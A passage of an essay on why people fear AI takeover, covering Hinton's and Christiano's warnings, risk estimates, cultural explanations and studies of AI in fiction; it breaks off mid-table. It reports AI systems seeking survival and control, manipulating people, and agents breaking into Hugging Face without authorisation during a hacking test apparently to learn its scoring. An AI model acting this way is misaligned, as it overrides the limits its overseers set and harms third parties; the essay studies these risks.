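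By August 2025, Hinton's warning no longer depended on a bad actor. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. This is Bostrom's instrumental convergence, and Hinton's reputation doesn't make the logic stronger. His experience is more relevant to whether networks trained by present methods will reason this way, but LeCun has comparable experience and thinks designers can prevent it.

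Hinton has also changed one of his examples. In 2024 he imagined an AI that stops climate change by wiping out life on Earth because it isn't clever enough to see that nobody wanted this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a later version, in which a moderately intelligent AI gets rid of people to reduce carbon dioxide, but a really smart one realises that people wanted a better world to live in. Hinton thus partly accepts Pinker's point that a superintelligence would not misunderstand a simple request. He still expects a benevolent superintelligence to take control much of the time, "because that's the way to get stuff done". That would be domination without extinction, similar to the rule of Asimov's Machines.

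Hinton also thinks machines would overcome resistance by manipulating people. In a television interview of October 2023, which Fortune (2024) quotes, he expected AI systems to be very good at this because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli. AI systems that talk to millions of people also get plenty of practice, which reading alone would not give them.

Hinton cites as evidence a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face without authorisation while taking a test of hacking skill. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The attack supports Hinton's account of subgoals because it shows that agents can override human limits while pursuing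 an ordinary goal, but it does not show a drive to dominate people.

### The mother and the baby

In One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, Hinton said he saw no chance of stopping AI development, so the only hope was to make a superintelligence benevolent. In Las Vegas he proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. He said a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He had been more cautious on BBC radio in December 2024, when he said there were very few examples and this was about the only one he knew.

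The claim is false if taken literally. In 1945 the American government controlled many of the country's best physicists and decided how to use the atomic bomb they had built, although some had petitioned against dropping it on Japan without warning. Courts convict clever fraudsters, and shareholders dismiss brilliant managers. A clever individual still needs sleep, money and other people's help, whereas an institution has many members and can use force.

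Hinton could reply that an institution may be more intelligent than any of its members, and that the gap in intelligence between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the one he fears between people and machines. Copies of a machine might also outnumber the people in the institution. The examples show that intelligence does not always bring control, but they give little reassurance about a machine vastly more capable than everyone.

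Toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite with no intelligence, affects the brains of infected rats and makes them less afraid of cats. This helps it reach the cats in which it reproduces. The example supports Hinton's idea in one respect, since a weaker being may gain more by influencing a stronger one's motives than by trying to outwit it.

Wiener used a different example, that of clever Greek slaves, who he assumed often dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. But the masters could sell or punish the slaves, so each controlled the other in a different sense.

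The same distinction raises a doubt about Hinton's example. A baby can wake its mother at night, but she controls its future, including where it lives and what it eats. A maternal superintelligence would therefore be a kind of benevolent ruler over people who never grow up and leave home. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". To anyone who values self-government, being unable to fire the AI is a serious drawback, and Underhill was in the same position with the humanoids.

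Boran calls the metaphor sexist, though not necessarily in intent. She argues that it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women, and that the idea of a maternal instinct is partly a myth. She also thinks a small, privileged group builds AI to serve the people who pay for it, and that better governance would do more good than an imagined caregiver. Replacing "mother" with "parent" would remove much of the sexism without changing Hinton's main argument.

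Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that maternal care depends on body chemistry and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine might acquire the motive to care another way, but IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method of instilling it. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, disagrees with him and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

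Hinton expects most machines with an instinct to care for people to keep it even if they can change it, because they won't want people to die. This follows from Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to protect its goals. But a machine would have the same reason to protect a badly designed instinct, so developers might get only one chance to design it well.

### The 10 to 20 per cent estimate

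According to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), Hinton estimated in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. He had previously said 10 per cent. He told Bartlett in 2025 that the figure was just "gut". In 2024 he had told METR that he personally put the risk above 50 per cent, but gave a lower figure because other people he knew thought it smaller. Adjusting for disagreement is sensible, but it means his public estimate partly repeats his colleagues' opinions.

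Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed a 10 per cent figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science". If Huang meant that nobody had calculated the figure, Hinton would agree. Global News' *Why the 'godfather of AI' says Industrial Revolution-style job changes loom* (2024) reports Hinton saying that past cases are a poor guide to AI, because the internet "wasn't producing beings more intelligent than us". But the lack of comparable cases makes an estimate close to zero equally hard to justify.

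Surveys show how Hinton's views compare with those of other researchers. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite. It contacted people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included specialists in AI risk and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events.

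| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI researchers (2023) | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI risk specialists (2022) | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | Median 3% |
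| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction caused by AI | To 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Hinton's estimate is at least twice the median researcher's, although he considers a shorter period and a narrower outcome. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who expected people to survive but lose power could also give a high figure. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome.

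The researchers' answers are not entirely consistent. AI Impacts also asked about disaster from AI advances in general, with no time limit, and the median answer was 5 per cent. The median for disaster from loss of control was 10 per cent, even though this is only one way AI advances could cause disaster and so cannot be more likely. Different respondents answered the two questions, but the most plausible explanation is that people think a disaster is more likely when they are given a cause. Only about 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and opinion may have changed since 2023.

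Superforecasters have more practice at prediction, but their record on AI is poor. In the tournament they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, because nobody would be left to check a prediction of extinction that came true.

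### Washington, Toronto and Dublin

On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a closed briefing for American senators. Afterwards, Ma reports, he told journalists that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. In an interview with *The Atlantic* the following week he called for independent evaluators to test AI models, and said that senators had responded well to a comparison with the testing of medicines. He wants regulation to work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. His advice on testing depends little on his estimate of the risk of extinction, since a person who put that risk at 1 per cent could still support such tests.

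In November Hinton passed on a more urgent warning from Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the text of three lectures in a Toronto series that Hinton hosts. Christiano sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. In the takeover he describes, even an American president could not stop the AI systems. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

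He also says that there is no quantitative model and no set of similar past events from which to work out a probability, so any number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. If h is a constant yearly risk that adds up to 15 per cent over three years, then

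(1 − h)³ = 0.85, so h ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3 per cent a year. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent over thirty years works out at between 0.35 and 0.74 per cent a year. The two men estimate different events, because a takeover need not kill everyone. But if Hinton accepts Christiano's figures, he should either raise his own estimate or explain why most takeovers would leave some people alive.

Christiano has seen more of current AI development than most people who comment on it, and he has advised the American government on testing advanced models. Some of his evidence is hard for outsiders to check. He said that three METR researchers spent weeks studying private data at the AI company Anthropic and reached conclusions similar to his, but could not publish the results. Infobae, citing *Gizmodo*, also notes that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though *Gizmodo*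 thought it cynical to consider only that. Hinton co-founded the charity that runs the lectures, but he gave up a well-paid job at Google to speak freely.

On 11 November Hinton said he had been telling people that AI might become more intelligent than them within ten years, and that it was "terrifying" to hear Christiano say this might happen in 18 months. Christiano's claim in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* is more specific. He says there is a real chance that within six to 18 months people will face AI systems that would be very hard to defeat if they tried to escape human control. This leaves open whether they would try.

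Two days later Hinton addressed the leaders of the European Union in Dublin. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind* relies on accounts from people who heard him. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said he described "enormous risks" from "runaway AI" and urged Europe to start a system of global governance. The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, said Hinton had made clear that he was a scientist and not a policy expert.

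The headline of Știrile ProTV's news report *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* attributes the three-year warning to Hinton, the "godfather" of AI, although Christiano made it. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026) has a similar headline, but the article distinguishes the two men's views.

A year earlier, more than 200 scientists and scholars had asked von der Leyen to withdraw her claims about how soon AI would match human reasoning. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, explain that the signatories objected to basing policy on speculation by technology executives with a financial interest in it. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, so the concern about financial interest applies much less to him. The objection to speculation still applies to his dates and percentages, but less to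 his proposal for independent tests, which would give governments evidence they could check.

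## Historical and political explanations of the fear

Hinton and Christiano give reasons for expecting machines to take control. Other scholars ask why so many people in the West found that idea plausible long before anyone could build an intelligent machine. Some look for the answer in the history of slavery, empire and religion, and others in the interests of the technology industry.

An explanation of why people hold the idea now may not explain how it began. Commercial motives, for example, might explain why executives repeat the idea, but they can't explain where Butler got it, because he had no technology company to promote.

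### Intelligence as a right to rule

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Stephen Cave, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. He calls it a "thick" concept, meaning one that evaluates as well as describes. Calling people intelligent ranks them as well as describing an ability, and he argues that this ranking has long helped to justify power.

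His history begins in ancient Greece. Plato proposed in the *Republic* that philosophers should be kings, a radical idea at the time. His pupil Aristotle used mental ability to defend a hierarchy that already existed. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that some people are marked out from birth to rule and others to be ruled, and that a person who lacks reason is a slave by nature. He ranks men who work with their minds above those who work with their bodies, men above women, and humans above other animals. In each case he thinks the lower group is better off with a master.

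By Cave's account, this view was far from dominant for most of the next two thousand years. Christians valued piety above mental ability, and kings claimed power from God or by descent. He dates the view's revival to the seventeenth century and gives mainly political reasons for it. Republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with what Thomas Jefferson later called a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talent. Europeans also needed a justification for conquering and enslaving other peoples, and they found one in Aristotle's argument. The Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda had already used it in 1550 to argue that the peoples of the Americas were natural slaves. Europeans used their technology to conquer, and came to treat it as proof of the superior minds that they believed entitled them to do so.

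In the nineteenth century, scientists tried to justify the ranking with numbers. They first measured skulls, but the results did not support it. In 1869 Darwin's cousin Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* that people inherit their mental ability and that it determines their success in life. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock, and wanted to discourage people he considered inferior from having children.

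In *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, Cave adds that the word "intelligence" became prominent only in this period. Earlier philosophers usually wrote about the mind or reason, which they assumed everyone had. Intelligence came in degrees, so psychologists could use it to rank people.

Alfred Binet designed his 1905 intelligence test to find French schoolchildren who needed special teaching. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a scale for everybody. Lewis Terman published the Stanford-Binet test in 1916, and during the First World War his circle tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results in 1923 to rank races, with northern Europeans at the top, and then created the SAT, the American college entrance test. He later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring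 about stricter immigration laws and keep segregation in place.

Cave argues that people who have absorbed the idea that the more intelligent are natural masters will understandably expect more intelligent machines to enslave them. He thinks affluent white men have the most to lose, because their privileges have rested on a claim to superior intelligence. They would have to cede their position to the machines or stop believing that intelligence confers it. People who already live under supposed superiors might be less concerned about a new one.

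### Testing Cave's explanation

Cave acknowledges that he is assuming the old ideas still shape beliefs, and he does not measure their effect on the fear of machines. He cites studies in which American students, Dutch teachers and others associated intelligence more with some racial groups than with others. Those studies suggest that people still rank one another in this way, but not that they extend the ranking to machines.

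The dates support only part of his account. Butler predicted the rise of the machines in a letter published in 1863, six years before *Hereditary Genius* and decades before Binet's test, so intelligence testing cannot have started the idea. Colonialism might have contributed to it. Butler was living in a British settler colony, and British troops invaded the Māori territory of Waikato a month after his letter appeared. But Butler compared the people of the future with horses and dogs, not with the colonised.

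Cave's examples from fiction are *R.U.R.*, *2001* and the *Terminator* films, but none of them fits his argument closely. Čapek's robots are intelligent but obey people for years, HAL wants to complete its mission, and Skynet attacks people because it regards them as a threat. Asimov's "Reason" is a better example, because Cutie takes over from engineers he considers inferior and promises to look after them, much as Aristotle thought a master looked after a natural slave.

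Cave also quotes the AI scholar Kate Crawford, who wrote in 2016 that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were "affluent white men". The same was true of many of the loudest voices on the other side, including Kurzweil, Pinker, LeCun and Andreessen, so wealth, race and sex can't explain why the two sides disagree. They might explain why the public heard more about this danger than about others.

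Some evidence goes against the prediction that less privileged people worry less. Surveys by the Pew Research Center have repeatedly found American women more concerned about AI than American men. However, Pew asked about AI in general, so the women may have been thinking about jobs or privacy.

The history of empire could also explain the fear without assuming that people believed in natural rank. In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells compares his Martian invaders with the European settlers who destroyed Aboriginal society in Tasmania. Cave cites the novel as an earlier version of the fear of intelligent machines. Readers who knew what better-armed invaders had done could find the novel frightening without thinking Europeans more intelligent than Tasmanians. If the fear comes from this history, it is a generalisation from real events and has more to do with power than with intelligence.

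Cave also questions the danger more directly by disputing Hawking and his co-authors' claim that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence. People in the eighteenth century gave much of the credit to hard work and frugality, and even Galton thought that ability needed zeal and labour. The psychologist Ian Deary notes that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom or leadership. If human success depended on many such qualities, a machine that was superior only at reasoning might not achieve much.

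Bostrom can answer that he defines superintelligence broadly enough to include social skill and creativity. This defends his claim that superintelligence would lead to power, but it also makes superintelligence harder to achieve, because engineers would have to build a machine that surpassed people in all those respects.

### Robots as slaves

Aristotle connected slavery with machines in the *Politics*, where he remarks that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. In *Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal observes that people who achieved a life of ease did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Giving a machine a mind, unlike giving it muscle power, might raise a serious moral problem. Dihal argues that if human slaves were right to rebel, people might have to consider intelligent machines justified in trying to break free.

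Dihal's essay is a chapter in *AI Narratives*, a history of stories about intelligent machines. According to Resenha Crítica's review of the book, another contributor, E. R. Truitt, finds artificial servants in medieval literature that spy, guard borders and work as slaves for the powerful. The idea of using such servants to maintain a social order is therefore much older than the computer.

The stories themselves support this reading, from the origin of the word "robot" to the way Asimov's characters address their machines.

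But Cave argues that people fear the machine as a natural master, while Dihal argues that they fear it as a slave with good reason to revolt. Slave owners feared revolts even while they insisted that slaves were less intelligent than they were, and between 1791 and 1804 the enslaved people of Haiti overthrew their owners. A fear that comes from slavery therefore requires the machine to have a grievance, but not to be more intelligent than people. This helps to explain Ellison's AM, but not Bostrom's paperclip machine, which has no grievance and would not stop if people treated it well.

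The descendants of slaves may also respond to the story differently. In *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?*, Mudede (2024) interprets "Clear", a 1983 track by the Detroit duo Cybotron, as a celebration of machines revolting and erasing everything human. Both members of Cybotron were Black, so this interpretation fits Cave's suggestion that people outside the elite might fear such machines less. However, it is only one track, and its few words are open to other interpretations.

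*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) lists slavery, racism and colonialism among the many subjects that writers explore through AI. It adds that science fiction lets the public consider whether a feared event is plausible. *R.U.R.* does both, since it is about exploited workers and about what might happen if a company sold armed robots to every government.

### The singularity as an apocalypse

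Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in 2008 that Moravec and Kurzweil had given Jewish and Christian ideas of the apocalypse a technological form. Ancient believers felt trapped in a corrupt world and a mortal body, and expected God to replace both with something perfect. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to do this, with enhanced or uploaded minds in place of resurrected bodies.

The anthropologist Beth Singler finds religious patterns among people who fear the machines too. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, known as Roko's basilisk, and said it had caused some readers psychological damage. In 2017 Singler compared the idea with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should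 believe in God because they risk an infinite loss if they don't.

In the forum's 2016 survey, about 84 per cent of those who answered the question had no religious beliefs, but only about 30 per cent came from families without any. A religious upbringing could therefore have influenced the way many of them pictured the future, though the survey can't show that it did.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes six stages of apocalyptic belief and finds them all in discussions of AI:

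1. The present world is bad. Human bodies and minds are flawed.
2. A prophecy promises change. AI will free people from their bodies.
3. A time of trials follows. Machines take people's jobs and upset society.
4. Humanity's survival is in doubt. A superintelligence may not share human values.
5. A higher power intervenes. A few researchers work out how to give the machine safe goals.
6. A perfect world begins. People live in abundance, perhaps forever.

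Thelot concludes from the likeness that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

Thelot, however, has to combine the beliefs of people who disagree to fill all six stages. The escape from the body comes from Kurzweil and Moravec, and the threat to survival comes mainly from people like Yudkowsky. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody survives the disaster, so there is no paradise for a chosen few. Geraci's comparison is more convincing because Kurzweil and Moravec hold most of the beliefs he describes.

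The pattern also fits warnings that were correct. In 1974 two chemists warned that common industrial gases could damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases. The layer is now recovering. The story has a prophecy, a danger, a rescue and a restored world.

Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. So many failures are a good reason to distrust another prediction from scripture, but they are much weaker evidence against one based on how machines learn.

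Thelot also asks who would benefit from the promised paradise, since only some people could afford longer lives or uploaded minds. That question matters whether or not the singularity resembles a religious belief.

### Silicon Valley's reflection

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang traces the fear to people who build and finance technology. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and eventually covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that this AI behaves like an ambitious start-up, which grows as fast as it can, destroys its competitors and ignores the damage. He thought people could just as reasonably imagine a superintelligence as a kindly genie or as a mathematician absorbed in abstract theorems. He thought Silicon Valley's leaders were probably sincere in their fear, but that they imagined a ruthless capitalist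 because they assumed a superintelligence would behave as they do.

Some definitions of AGI fit this picture. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows that each definition includes a judgement about which abilities are valuable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing whether a machine could turn 100,000 dollars into a million within several months. The engineer Steve Wozniak instead suggested testing whether a machine could go into an ordinary American house and make coffee. Someone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to make money may find it easier to imagine an intelligent machine as a ruthless competitor.

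The argument about runaway goals began outside Silicon Valley. Wiener was in Massachusetts when he described his bottle factory in 1960, and Bostrom was at Oxford when he introduced the paperclip machine in 2003. Both examples are about manufacturing, so business may have influenced how people illustrate the argument, though Omohundro made the same point with a chess-playing robot.

Chiang's comparison can also support the warning. He says corporations lack insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether their course of action is a good idea. Yet they consist of people who have that ability. If powerful organisations can pursue a narrow goal despite the people inside them, a machine without such people might do so more thoroughly.

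### The ideologies behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of related ideologies. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they call the group TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds through technology. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

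Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from eugenics and have inspired both the people racing to build AGI and those who warn that it may kill everyone. They add that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so engineers should build systems with defined purposes.

Part of this history is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. But people whose ideas share an origin don't necessarily hold the same beliefs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that sceptics about AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. An effective altruist who pays for mosquito nets may have no interest in AGI, and Yudkowsky wants to stop the research that Kurzweil welcomes.

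Their point about testing does not depend on the history. Someone who fears extinction could accept it as readily as someone who thinks that fear is absurd.

### Superintelligence as a strategy for power

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives more weight to money in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He thinks talk of superintelligence is less a warning than "a strategy for power". Executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI warn of catastrophe while they race to build the technology. O'Sullivan argues that these warnings make them look like the only people responsible enough to build it, attract investment that their ordinary business results would not justify, and make rules about surveillance or working conditions seem trivial.

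O'Sullivan argues that repetition has made the prediction look inevitable. He says the usual forecast, human-level AI within a couple of decades, is close enough to justify spending now but far enough away to postpone accountability. Effective altruists have also paid for research and encouraged their supporters to work in government, so he thinks the idea has spread more through money and political access than through agreement among experts.

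O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board questioned his candour, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit". The episode does show that Microsoft and the staff had more power than the board. But the board had a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to its investors, and at least some people took that mission seriously enough to act against the company's commercial interests.

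O'Sullivan's examples of regulation also fit his argument poorly. He says the companies' role as guardians requires minimal regulation, yet he complains that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its firmest obligations on the developers of the largest models, which are the same companies. He could answer that large companies can afford rules that would ruin small rivals. That may be true, but he would need evidence of what the companies lobbied for.

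He credits Yudkowsky's circle with clarifying questions about control that later helped more practical work, and he praises Bostrom for organising incoherent fears into a rigorous framework. He objects mainly to what happens when companies and politicians take up these ideas. He also claims that fear of extinction draws attention away from present harms, a claim other researchers have tested.

### Three manifestos compared

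Oldenburg and Papyshev examined three texts, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen and DAIR. For each one, they asked what future it describes, what social order it favours, what role it gives to science and how much it suggests people can change.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control the research | Abundance through constant growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
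| Who should lead | International authorities | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities affected |
| Science and technology | Capable of great progress or destruction | The answer to every material problem | Political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
| What people can do | Agree on an "off switch" before it is too late | Remove obstacles to innovation | Organise and share power over research |

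Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents one future as fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy. This stretches the meaning of determinism. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die early thinks the patient can still change the outcome, and MIRI must think the same of people, since it asks for an off switch. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that each text leaves out most of the possibilities between its preferred future and disaster.

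They find similar assumptions in government policy. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations as a sign of danger, as if more computing always meant more risk. But they say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews to find out, so their comparison can't show that a manifesto influenced a law.

They would like governments to run small trials, record the harm AI systems do and revise the rules accordingly, just as American nuclear regulators learned from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They acknowledge the objection that nobody could learn from a permanent takeover, but leave it unresolved.

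### Origins and truth

Even if one of these explanations is correct, it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. Judging a belief true or false only by its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. For example, the statistical ideas of correlation and regression are still sound, although Galton, who developed them while studying heredity, was a eugenicist. Cave avoids the fallacy because he explains the fear of superintelligence without claiming to refute it, and he takes no position on the science of general intelligence. Thelot commits it by treating the warnings' resemblance to older prophecies as a reason to give them less weight in policy.

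The origin of a warning does matter to people who have to rely on the speaker's word. Let D mean that the danger is real, and W that an executive warns of it. Then

odds of D after the warning = odds of D before it × P(W given D) ÷ P(W given not D).

If the executive would profit from the warning whether or not the danger is real, and so would be equally likely to give it in either case, the warning gives listeners no evidence about the danger. Those who had put the risk at 10 per cent should keep it there. So if O'Sullivan is right about the executives' motives, people should ignore their warnings, but they have no reason to lower an estimate they reached on other grounds.

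One of those other grounds is instrumental convergence, which depends on a machine's goal and its ability to plan, not on the belief that the intelligent deserve to rule. In the text that Oldenburg and Papyshev studied, MIRI argues that keeping people around would probably not be the most efficient way for an AI to solve any of its problems, whereas the master in Aristotle's account had a use for his slaves.

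When Grba criticises Bostrom, he overlooks that Bostrom treats domination as a means, not an ultimate purpose. Grba accepts that Stuart Russell's version of the danger requires no will to power, only a machine that pursues a fixed objective too simply. But he reads Bostrom as saying that any intelligent actor will tend to dominate because evolution made humans and animals that way, and he replies that software would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose.

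Cave's history is still useful for judging how confident people should be, because someone who grew up believing that intelligence is the source of all power may accept too easily that a clever machine's plan would succeed.

Many people who have warned about AI had no AI business to protect. Butler, Turing and Wiener wrote before there was an AI industry, and Hinton had left Google when he began to warn the public. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the research AI companies depend on. Such people may gain fame, donations or book sales, but not the commercial power O'Sullivan describes. People who play down the danger have interests too. Andreessen invests in technology companies and could lose money if governments regulated them strictly, so anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of his interests should also discount Andreessen's reassurance.

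### Evidence that would test the explanations

A survey could test Cave's claim about who fears superintelligence. Researchers would ask people how strongly they believe that the more intelligent should rule (H), how far their own position depends on a reputation for intelligence (R), and how much they fear a machine takeover (F). They could then fit the equation

F = a + bH + cR + dHR.

Cave's account predicts that b is positive, because people who believe in rule by the intelligent should be more afraid of a superior machine. It also predicts that d is positive, because the belief should matter most to people whose rank depends on it. The researchers would have to control for knowledge of AI, since people in such positions may have read more about the subject. If b and d were close to zero, Cave could still be right about how the idea began, but not about what sustains it.

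An experiment would give better evidence of cause. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either a defence of rule by the most intelligent or a neutral text, then ask everyone what they expect a superintelligent machine to do. A short text can't reproduce centuries of culture, so a null result would be hard to interpret.

Chiang's explanation predicts that the founders of fast-growing companies imagine more ruthless machines than academics who know as much about AI. O'Sullivan's explanation predicts that companies warn most often when they are raising money or trying to influence a law, and that executives sound less afraid in private than in public.

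Private emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that in 2017 two of its other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him about the need to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, and that Musk himself might end up with absolute control. The emails suggest that their fear was sincere, but at least part of it was about what other people would do with AGI.

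## Counts of stories and comparisons between countries

Scholars who explain the fear of intelligent machines usually assume that it is common in the West and rarer elsewhere. Other researchers have tried to measure how common it is by classifying stories, coding newspaper articles and surveying the public. Fewer studies compare countries, and few of those cover domination.

### Hopes and fears in 300 works

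Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted the themes into four pairs, each consisting of a hope and a matching fear:

- Immortality is the hope for a much longer life, and inhumanity is the fear of losing one's identity.
- Ease is the hope for a life without work, and obsolescence is the fear of becoming redundant.
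- Gratification is the hope that AI will fulfil people's desires, and alienation is the fear that people will no longer need one another.
- Dominance is the hope of using AI to gain power over others, and uprising is the fear that AI will turn against its owners.

Both halves of each pair involve control. In *Colossus*, for example, a government that wants an advantage over its enemies ends up obeying its own computer.

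Machine rule doesn't fit neatly into the last pair. Williamson's humanoids take over by offering people ease, and Forster's Machine becomes indispensable in much the same way. A count of uprisings alone would leave out both stories.

The four pairs show which themes writers have used, but a count of how often they use them would require a representative sample. Famous works are a poor substitute. Suppose that a share p of all AI stories are about a takeover, and that such a story is r times as likely as any other to become famous. Then

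takeover stories as a share of famous ones = rp ÷ (rp + 1 − p).

If p is 10 per cent and r is 5, takeovers make up about 36 per cent of the famous stories. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a fairly rare plot could seem like the usual one.

Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) studied 115 fictional AI systems in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. They chose the systems with help from six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers, because a keyword search would miss the many older stories that contain an artificial mind but never use the term "AI". The systems were chosen to vary in intelligence and social role, and they fell into four groups: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. Choosing for variety keeps famous rebels from dominating the sample, but the sample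 can't then show how common rebels are.

The University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI Relationships in Fiction* (2026), a summary of another Japanese study, describes a similar range of fictional AI systems. They may be tools, helpers, companions or equal partners, and only some pursue their own goals.

### How fictional machines decide

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) appears to measure directly how badly fictional machines behave. The researchers asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical decision, and it listed 824, including 95 science books. The model then wrote 9,056 questions about those decisions from memory, each with alternative answers. According to the paper, the machines chose what humans would want only 21.2 per cent of the time.

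That figure is based on 51 questions whose answers were labelled by three people, not on all 824 works. The questions came from *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *2001*, *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence* is not fiction, and four of the six works are famous for machines that kill people. If each question supplied at most one decision, the only fraction that rounds to 21.2 per cent is 7 out of 33. Even if those 33 decisions were a random sample from science fiction, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 11 to 38 per cent.

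The model also got some of the plots wrong. In its question about *The Terminator*, Skynet decides to attack to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it sees people as a threat. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge the mistake and argue that an altered dilemma can still test an AI system. They are right, but such errors make the questions a less reliable record of what authors wrote.

Their analysis of motives covers far more works. The model tagged the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works.

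| Reason for the machine's bad decision | Share |
|---|---|
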